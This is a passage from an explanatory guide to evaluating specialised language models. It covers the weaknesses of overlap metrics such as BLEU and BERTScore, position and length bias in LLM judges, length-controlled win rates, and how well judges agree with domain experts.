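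Without such a check, a percentage gain in BLEU can be misleading. The BLEU score of Sun and colleagues' medical model rose by 549%, but this was a gain of only 1.83 points out of 100. The same gain from a starting score of 30 would be an improvement of 6%. Calculated the same way, AstroLLaMA's BLEU score is 81% higher than Claude's, although Claude solved far more problems.

Averages this low can also depend on very few answers. Sun and colleagues calculated BLEU on 84 conversations, so two answers that each rose by 77 points could produce the whole gain in the average if the other 82 stayed the same. The improvement was probably more widespread, because a rank-based test also favoured the fine-tuned model (p = 0.004), but this is stronger evidence only that the wording moved closer to the reference.

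A low score may also contain a large share of accidental matches. *RECOM* (2026) reports overlap scores for models' answers to 11,528 Reddit posts. One model, Granite, had an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.22 when compared with real replies to the post and 0.16 when compared with random replies. Almost three quarters of its score therefore did not depend on any connection with the question. The ROUGE-1 score of Sun and colleagues' model rose from 0.18 to 0.22, but their test is too different from *RECOM*'s to use the same baseline for accidental matches. Any developer can calculate a baseline by shuffling the reference answers and scoring the model again.

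No doctor graded the answers, and the 20 from each model that GPT-4 graded were far too few to settle whether the medical model had improved. Its average mark for accuracy fell from 2.80 to 2.65 out of 5, but judging by the p-value of 0.69, the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.6. An 80% chance of detecting a half-point change would have required nearly 90 graded answers from each model, about as many as the 84 that Sun and colleagues had already used for BLEU.

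### Comparing meanings

Researchers have proposed several replacements for counting shared words. One of them, BERTScore, uses a neural network to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It repeats this from the reference's words to get recall, and combines the two into an F1 score, as ROUGE does. A paraphrase can score well because words such as "physician" and "doctor" have similar numbers.

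BERTScore was much better than BLEU on Galen's recipes and a little better in botany, where its correlation with accuracy was 0.32. In astronomy, its correlation with correctness was −0.11. For model-written solutions to the 15 German exam cases, its correlation with the judge model's scores was 0.48, while BLEU's was 0.58.

BERTScore also gives similar scores to models of very different quality. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek school exams, the models' average BERTScores all lay between 64% and 71%. A judge model gave 31% to a model with a BERTScore of 66% on one exam, and 83% to a model with a BERTScore of 69% on another.

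Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found an even narrower range. They compared 15 models' answers to 737 questions with reference answers written for the test. The average BERTScores ran from 0.699 to 0.717, and they concluded that the metric did little to separate the models. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, because the averages have a correlation of 0.73 with the study's main measure of correctness, so the tiny differences do contain some information. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B both had an average BERTScore of 0.712, while their correctness scores were 0.45 and 0.34.

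Metrics trained on human ratings can fail badly on specialised text. COMET gave 73% to a translation of a Galen recipe that contained 13 critical errors and that the specialists had rated 0 out of 100. The specialists rated the two worst recipe passages 57 points lower on average than the other recipes, but COMET scored them only about 5 points lower. COMET was trained on modern text, and it can give a fluent translation a high score even if the translation names the wrong plant or mineral.

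The share of rare words in the Greek was a clearer warning sign. In the two passages with disastrous translations, more than 40% of the vocabulary was rare or absent in a large collection of ancient Greek texts, compared with less than 25% in every other passage. Developers can use this measure to decide which translations an expert should read first, but not to grade them.

### Comparing facts

Radiology reports show why some researchers prefer to compare facts rather than words. Suppose the reference report reads "there is no evidence of pneumothorax" (pneumothorax is a collapsed lung). A model that leaves out "no" reverses the diagnosis but gets a ROUGE-1 score of 91, while one that correctly writes "no collapsed lung seen" gets 20.

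A fact-based metric extracts the findings from both reports and then compares them. CheXbert, a program for chest X-ray reports, sorts findings into 14 categories and labels each as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. It can detect the reversed diagnosis because "present" does not match "absent". RadGraph extracts a more detailed network of body parts, observations and the relations between them.

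These programs can misread a report, and CheXbert cannot count a finding outside its categories. A simple count of matching facts also gives a missed tumour the same weight as a missed scar. In *Evaluating Progress in Automatic Chest X-ray Radiology Report Generation*, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared several metrics with radiologists' judgements. A combination of metrics agreed with the radiologists better than any existing metric alone.

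Manrique and colleagues used a more general method for Colombian law. Two judge models separately compared the statements in each answer with those in the reference. Three quarters of the correctness score was an F1 score for matching facts, and the rest measured similarity of meaning. This suits a field where one number can decide whether an answer is right. For example, one question asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator.

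To check the results, Manrique and colleagues had another judge model grade a sample of the answers against a rubric. A legal expert and two students then graded 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. The judge's ranking of the 15 models correlated at 0.88 with the expert team's and was almost identical to the ranking from the fact-based score. This supports both automatic methods for ranking models, but it is not evidence about BLEU, which Manrique and colleagues calculated but did not include in the check.

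The two methods agreed much less on individual answers, with a correlation of 0.56. The judge was also too strict, rating 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the expert team rated 41.8% as useful.

Comparing facts does not remove the influence of length either. Models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher correctness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This may be because stronger models include more correct material, but the score could also favour models that list everything that might be relevant.

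### Running the code

Developers can often check a model's code by running it on a set of inputs and seeing whether it gives the right outputs, instead of comparing its text with a reference. In the table below, the reference is a line of code that calculates a price after a discount, and the other two lines are possible answers.

| Line of code | BLEU-4 | Result for a price of 100 and a discount of 20% |
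|---|---|---|
| `return price * ( 1 - discount )` (reference) | 100 | 80 |
| `return price * ( 1 + discount )` | 59 | 120 |
| `return price - price * discount` | 0 | 80 |

The second line adds the discount instead of subtracting it, but it shares most of its symbols with the reference. The third line is correct but shares no run of three symbols with the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced a widely used set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs written by real models often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

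Running the code measures what the user cares about, at least for the inputs the developer tries. A program can pass every test and still fail on an unusual input, so the quality of the tests matters as much as the quality of a rubric's criteria.

Few specialised fields can rely on this method alone. A developer of a space-engineering model can check its figure for a satellite's orbital period by calculation, but no calculation can show whether the model has explained well why the orbit is decaying.

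## How answer order, length and style change win rates

Someone comparing two explanations of a satellite's decaying orbit should judge them on content, but the choice can also depend on which comes first, how long each one is, and whether it has headings and bullet points. Length and layout matter especially for a specialised model, because fine-tuning changes the length and layout of its answers as well as its knowledge.

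### Answer order

To measure position bias, a developer gives the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, the order decided the result rather than the content.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of similar answers to see whether judges kept their verdicts. GPT-4 did so in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude in only 24%. Many newer judges still fail this check, especially on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The table shows how often five of the judges gave contradictory verdicts after a swap.

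| Judge | Creative writing | Clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.2 was no more consistent than chance on the clinical reviews, since a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would contradict itself on half the pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was much more consistent, but it agreed with the experts in only 54% of its verdicts on the same reviews, and guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 agreed with them in 41%.

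The effect of answer order is usually smaller on short, general answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers. They measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from one half, so a judge that always chose the same position would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so some judges may do better in normal use.

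A judge could also score zero on this measure while often contradicting itself, if it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

The direction of the bias depends on the material as well as the judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on some pairs when the texts were swapped. It had chosen the first text in 97% of these pairs when judging how easy school texts were to read, but in 3% when judging student essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second answer in both orders 794 times and the first answer in both orders once. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on answers from the developer's own field rather than take it from a published table.

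Repeating the same comparison reveals that some verdicts change by chance, but it doesn't reveal position bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated their questions, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the answers to 29 questions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Minimising the randomness in the judges' output lowered the share of differing verdicts to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

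Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of the questions. This is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers that the study counts as first, as Yagubyan acknowledges, so it may have favoured its own writing. The paper describes the display order as random, which makes it unclear how often those answers were shown first.

People have position bias too, as the preference for the left-hand answer in Arena's newer votes showed.

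### Correcting for order

Suppose a specialised model gives the better answer in 70% of its comparisons with a baseline. The judge picks the first answer in 20% of the pairs, regardless of quality, and the better answer in the other 80%.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 20% of comparisons regardless of quality and decides the rest on merit. If the specialised model gives the better answer in 70% of both groups, it wins 56% of all comparisons on merit (70% of 80%). Its win rate is 76% when the developer always shows its answer first, because it also wins the 20% decided by position, and 56% when its answer is always second. Averaging over both orders gives 66%, because the position-based verdicts split evenly between the models. Counting only pairs where the judge picks the same model in both orders gives the correct 70%.

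That last result assumes that the specialised model deserves to win the same share of the pairs the judge decides by position as it does of all pairs. The right-hand column of the table shows the result if those pairs are ties on merit instead. The model still deserves a 70% win rate overall, so it must win 75% of the remaining pairs.

| How the developer calculates the win rate | Position decides a fair sample of pairs | Position decides only the ties |
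|---|---|---|
| Specialised model always first | 76% | 80% |
| Specialised model always second | 56% | 60% |
| Average over both orders | 66% | 70% |
| Consistent verdicts only | 70% | 75% |

Real judges seem to be closer to the right-hand column. Brocai and Becker tested GPT-5.4-mini on school texts that teachers had already compared for difficulty. When the two texts were swapped, the model kept its verdict on 96% of pairs in the quarter that the teachers placed furthest apart, but on only 66% in the closest quarter. Counting only consistent verdicts therefore tends to leave out close pairs and exaggerate the better model's lead.

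Averaging is usually safer, but it can understate the lead when the judge contradicts itself on many pairs that aren't close. If a judge contradicts itself on 55.6% of pairs, a model that wins every consistent verdict gets an average win rate of 72%. Developers should report the share of contradictory verdicts along with the win rate, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters.

Zheng and colleagues suggested recording a tie when swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. If a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same win rate as averaging the two verdicts. Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same win rate on average with half as many judgements, but the result is noisier and the developer can't tell which verdicts depended on order.

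A judge with severe position bias can still rank items well if the developer has it judge each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the school-text pairs. But the ranking Brocai and Becker calculated from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano gave the same verdict on 78% of the pairs, yet its correlation was only 0.69. Gemma's verdicts on the clearest pairs were enough to put the texts roughly in order. This is somewhat reassuring for ranking models, but much less so for measuring by how much the best model wins.

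### Length and formatting

Position bias is easy to isolate because swapping two answers changes only their order. Length bias is harder to measure, since a longer answer usually contains more information.

Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias had become small, at least with their instructions to the judge, after finding that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The correlation alone isn't enough to show this, because it also depends on whether the longer answers are better. A judge with no length bias would still choose longer answers more often if they were better, and a preference for long answers could cancel out a tendency for the longer ones to be worse.

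Experiments that rewrite the answers are more informative. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs in which people had identified the better answer. A language model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one while trying to preserve the quality of both, and another model checked that the better answer was still better. After the rewriting, GPT-3.5-Turbo misjudged 66.0% of the pairs it had previously judged correctly, compared with 41.2% for Qwen3-8B, 30.5% for o4-mini and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

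A similar experiment gave the worse answer more attractive formatting and removed formatting from the better one. This overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 13.7% of o4-mini's, so Claude was more sensitive to formatting even though it had less length bias. These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the changed verdicts may also be legitimate, because shortening an answer can remove details that made it better.

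In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by building answers of known quality. Each answer combined a fixed number of true and false statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. They then added empty, authoritative-sounding phrases to some of the answers, regardless of quality. The judges compared every pair in a set of 30 answers, five of which contained only true statements.

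The table shows results for six of the 15 judges. A length coefficient of 1 means the empty phrases multiply an answer's odds of winning by about 2.7. A positive position coefficient means the judge favours the first answer. The last two columns show what share of the five best answers were in the top five of the ranking calculated from the judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Length coefficient | Position coefficient | Best answers found | Best answers found after correction |
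|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 93% | 87% |

Length bias was strong in most of the cheap judges. Xu and colleagues describe it as absent in the frontier judges, which is a slight overstatement given Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient and the one to three sets of answers behind each frontier result. The task was also easy for a knowledgeable judge, because only the best answers were free of false statements. A small length bias might still decide comparisons between two good models. Several frontier judges also had a clear position bias, but it did little harm here because every pair appeared in both orders.

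The result is still a useful warning to developers who choose a cheap judge because they need thousands of comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reduce length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The five cheap judges with strong length bias found 61% of the best answers both with and without a majority vote across the two orders.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that most judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages. A model adapted to German could therefore lose some comparisons simply because the baseline replies in English.

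### Length-controlled win rates

Yann Dubois and three colleagues published the best-known correction for length in 2024, as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It adjusts AlpacaEval's win rates against a fixed baseline by using a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, it is:

Log-odds of a win = model term + length term + question term

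The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even match. The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the question term allows for some questions suiting one model better than the other. The length term is:

Length term = φ × tanh((length of the model's answer − length of the baseline's answer) ÷ s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the regression estimates φ from the judge's verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so a difference of 2,000 words has little more effect than a difference of 1,000.

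After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the model's chance of winning for every prompt. The average of these chances is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's and nothing else changed.

If the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the question term is zero, the log-odds of winning are 0.8, or a 69% chance. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2, or a 55% chance. The model still appears better than the baseline but loses most of its lead.

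Dubois and colleagues tested length-controlled win rates by telling the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to write more or less. Its ordinary win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when verbose, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction removed most of the benefit of writing more.

Controlling for answer length also changed the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose, while the biggest losses were among open models trained on human or AI preferences. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the new ranking was closer to what Arena's voters preferred, but it doesn't show that the adjustment removed only bias, because the voters also tended to prefer longer answers.

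### Style control for human voters

In August 2024, Arena published its own correction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang). The paper added four features to the Bradley-Terry fit that turns votes into ratings: the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates each feature's effect on the votes together with the models' ratings, so the ratings describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

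Arena measures the length difference relative to the total length of both answers:

Length difference = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in the longer pair.

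Suppose two models have equal ratings before the correction, and one always writes twice as much as the other, a difference of a third of a unit. If a full unit of length difference is worth 120 rating points, the longer answers gain that model 40 points. Its corrected rating is therefore 40 points below the other model's, and the formula predicts that it would win 44% of comparisons at equal length instead of 50%. The figure of 120 is invented, but Arena estimates the real one from the votes.

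After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to the number of emojis in an answer and its emotional tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Showdown, a rival arena run by Scale AI, also corrects for how long an answer takes to load, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Loading time could matter to a hospital choosing a system, but it is not evidence of medical knowledge.

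Good presentation can outweigh factual errors when answers are judged. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of crowd workers, experts and LLM judges, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with specific measures of world knowledge, safety or the ability to follow instructions. A specialised model's win rate could therefore rise after fine-tuning because its answers are better presented, even if it has learned nothing about its field.

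### When a longer answer is a better one

Removing the effect of length can also remove real quality. If a pharmacist asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, a good answer might explain the risk of bleeding, suggest an alternative and say when to call a doctor. It is longer than "no, avoid it" because it contains more useful information. If judges often prefer answers like this, the regression will attribute part of their preference to length and understate the advantage of the model that writes them.

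The regression shows that length and votes are correlated, but not that length caused the votes. Li and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better. Arena gives the same warning about emotional tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

Xu and colleagues used the correct verdicts in LLMBar, a test that includes attractive but wrong answers, to fit a correction for length and formatting. In one group of these misleading pairs, the correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct verdicts from 58% to 86%. Agreement barely changed on ordinary pairs, where the judge did not favour longer answers more than it should have.

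On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores. The method found 52% of the best summaries without a correction for length and 43% with it. In simulations, the correction made results worse once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

A length-controlled win rate may understate a specialised model's progress, while a raw win rate may overstate it. Reporting both, along with the average length of each model's answers, shows how much the result depends on the length correction. If both rates favour the specialised model, its lead is unlikely to come from length alone. If they disagree, the developer needs other evidence to decide which is more accurate.

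### Why comparisons alone cannot settle the question

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proved that comparisons between fixed answers cannot separate a judge's taste for length from the answers' true quality. Suppose a judge prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Advantage in quality of the longer answer | Judge's bonus per extra 100 words | Predicted log-odds |
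|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 |

The longer answer could be better, equally good or worse. More answers don't help, because every new answer brings its own unknown quality, which can absorb any change in the bonus for length. In general, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A, shown first, to answer B are:

Log-odds = qA − qB + c × (xA − xB) + p

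Here q is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's taste for length and p is the advantage of coming first. If we add d × x to the quality of every answer and subtract d from c, the two changes cancel out and every predicted verdict stays the same, for any value of d. We therefore cannot tell from the verdicts which values of q and c are correct.

Xu and colleagues found, using 48 sets of answers, that making 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the preference for longer answers. A program can still produce a ranking corrected for length, but only by adding an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The correction worked in their experiment with true and false statements because they had constructed the answers so that this assumption held.

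Showing the same two answers in both orders changes only their positions, so the verdicts can be used to estimate position bias. Length bias is harder to estimate because a fixed answer's length does not vary separately from its quality. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose estimating quality, position bias and length bias together, and argue that this would produce reliable rankings from fewer comparisons. They are right that collecting more verdicts does not remove a bias, but estimating length bias for fixed answers requires information from outside the comparisons.

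The proof doesn't apply in quite the same way to Arena or AlpacaEval, which rate models rather than single answers. Each model has one overall rating but writes answers of different lengths, so the regression can estimate how strongly the length of a model's answers is associated with winning. As Li and colleagues object, it still can't show whether the longer answers won because the judge likes length or because they were better.

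Researchers can measure a judge's preference for length directly by having it compare a short and a long version of the same content. If the versions are equally good, any consistent preference must come from length. When Xu and colleagues added such pairs, the verdicts contained information about this preference, which they had lacked before, and more comparisons provided more of it. It is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its quality, though. An extra sentence about side effects adds content, while an obviously empty one may lower the judge's rating. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, preferred elaborate phrasing but penalised plain filler.

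The other way is to have experts in the field compare a small sample of answers. The developer then applies the length correction only if the corrected results agree with the experts at least as well as the uncorrected ones. When Xu and colleagues tested this rule, samples of ten or more trusted comparisons never led to a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. However, the rule accepted only 34% of helpful corrections with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40. Chiang and colleagues' fact-checkers needed three to five minutes per comparison. At that rate, 40 comparisons would take an expert between two hours and three hours and 20 minutes.

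## Do the voters and judges know the subject?

A judge that ignores answer order, length and formatting can still pick the wrong answer because it doesn't know the subject. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a tooth extraction, two models may give opposite answers that are both short, clear and polite. Only someone who knows the medical guidelines can tell which is right. Specialised models have to answer questions like this, but most of the people and models that compare their answers are not specialists.

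### ChatGPT's imitators

In early 2023, several research groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

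The table shows how much of ChatGPT's style one model, LLaMA, had learned. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, and their similarity is roughly the most an imitator could achieve.

| | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Single-word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

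The imitation models did not become more accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, the score of the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the best imitation model explained how one family of machine-learning algorithms improves on another. It copied ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was wrong.

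Word overlap with ChatGPT more than doubled in the same models that the crowd workers rated highly. A change of style could have raised both the overlap and the ratings, but a developer might have presented them as independent signs of progress.

The crowd workers' preference was partly justified, though, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitators were much better at this. The workers never judged the Natural Questions answers, so the study doesn't show how often they preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Some of the fall in accuracy may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer and the imitators had learned to write like a chatbot.

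Narrower training worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27. Developers of specialised models do something closer to this, so the study does not prove that such training teaches only style. Here too, some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words.

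GPT-4 also compared the answers, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers', though they favoured ChatGPT slightly more. Replacing the crowd with a judge model would therefore not have exposed the problem.

### Judges compared with specialists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether a judge model picks the same answers as a specialist would. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them. In each field, ten specialists (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer to each question. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field.

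| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between specialists | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a better substitute for lay people than for specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly on the preferences of lay people. In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas the specialists often wanted something short that a patient could follow. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often failed to flag such problems.

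These percentages rest on few questions. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert added one agreement in each field, and the gap between lay people and specialists is four or five questions. Szymanski and colleagues report that gap as highly significant, which seems overconfident with so few questions.

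GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer judges may do better. In EuroExec, the newer DeepSeek v4-Pro agreed with individual business experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. Reasoning may help too. According to *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), models that reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, have agreed with medical experts better than ordinary models have. The same paper cites work by Maina and colleagues in which GPT-5 and Gemini differed from clinicians in how leniently they marked.

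### MedHELM's jury

A group of judges might do better than one. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 35 sets of medical tasks and used a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to grade the open-ended answers. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's final score was the average of the nine marks.

To check the jury, 20 clinicians marked samples of the same answers, 56 in all. The table shows how well the jury and two automatic metrics agreed with the clinicians' average mark, and how well pairs of clinicians agreed with each other. The measure is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

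| | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.474 | 0.305 | 0.625 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| BERTScore | 0.441 | 0.250 | 0.668 |
| Pairs of clinicians | 0.426 | 0.458 | 0.520 |

The data are too thin to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury mirrors clinical judgement better than overlap metrics do and is therefore a valid substitute for clinicians. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and 0 to 0.63 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L did better than the jury on clinical notes, perhaps because a good note has to reuse the terms from the consultation, and BERTScore did slightly better than the jury on patients' questions.

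The comparison with clinicians also favours the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's marks with the average of several clinicians' marks, but compared each clinician's marks with those of just one other clinician.

Even the best of these figures is lower than it looks, because this version of the measure describes the reliability of two raters' average. For standardised marks, the ordinary correlation is:

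r = intraclass correlation ÷ (2 − intraclass correlation)

The jury's 0.474 falls to about 0.31, and ROUGE-L's 0.361 falls to 0.22. BLEU's correlations with expert marks, 0.22 in botany and 0.27 in business advice, were not much lower than the jury's reduced figure. A single mark from this jury is therefore weak evidence of an answer's quality, although the jury's errors may average out when it ranks models.

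A judge's knowledge also varies by language. Zhou and colleagues, who found a general preference for English answers, also had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer in the same language, using exam questions from 57 subjects in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B did little better than guessing. The study examined one judge by subject and found a wider gap between English and other languages in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. A developer of a legal model in a less common language therefore has more reason to check the judge than a developer of an engineering model in English.

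### Giving the judge the answer

Manvattira and colleagues reported much closer agreement with specialists in their study of 5G mobile networks. Their system, DeepSpecs, looks up passages in the 5G standards and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. A judge model compared its answers with those of other systems. Experts judged 144 of the pairs again, and the judge model's verdicts matched theirs in 92.4% of cases. Most disagreements were about close pairs.

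If the 144 pairs were independent, the true rate of agreement is probably between 87% and 96%. Some agreement would be expected because many of the systems differed greatly in quality. Across the study's main comparisons, someone who always chose the stronger system would have matched the judge about 75% of the time. If the 144 pairs were typical, the judge and the experts must also have agreed about individual answers.

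Unlike GPT-4 in dietetics, this judge was given an expert-written reference answer, often called a gold answer, with each question. Suppose the question is how long a phone should wait before it retries a failed connection, and the two answers give different times. The judge only has to check which time matches the reference, a kind of text comparison that language models do well, instead of recalling the right figure from standards that run to thousands of pages.

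Manvattira and colleagues did not report a run without the reference, so its contribution to the 92.4% is unknown. The dietetics study isn't a fair comparison because it used a different judge, a different field and questions with more than one good answer. References helped one judge only slightly in the 2025 translation contest, but translation judges can check answers against a source text. References should help more when the judge has no such text.

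Giving the judge a reference answer brings back some of BLEU's problems in a milder form. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, so "5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at dinner" should no longer score below an overdose. But it may mark down a correct answer that the reference's author didn't think of, and the reference is no help in checking claims it doesn't cover. The 5G judge also had to consider how helpful each explanation was, partly using its own knowledge.

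References can also be faulty. Some in MedHELM contained details from a patient's record that the models had not been given. Bedi and colleagues used a judge model to find the faulty references and recalculated the scores without them, but the models' ranking did not change.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and other models. The models recognised their own summaries more often than chance and tended to prefer them to the others. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew roughly in proportion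 to how well they recognised it.

In 2025, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the model could easily predict. This held whether or not the model had written the text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so it may favour them partly because they are predictable, even if it can't identify them as its own.

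Familiarity explains only part of a judge's preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared a judge's preferences between English and Chinese answers with the difference in perplexity and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4. The difference in perplexity therefore accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences.

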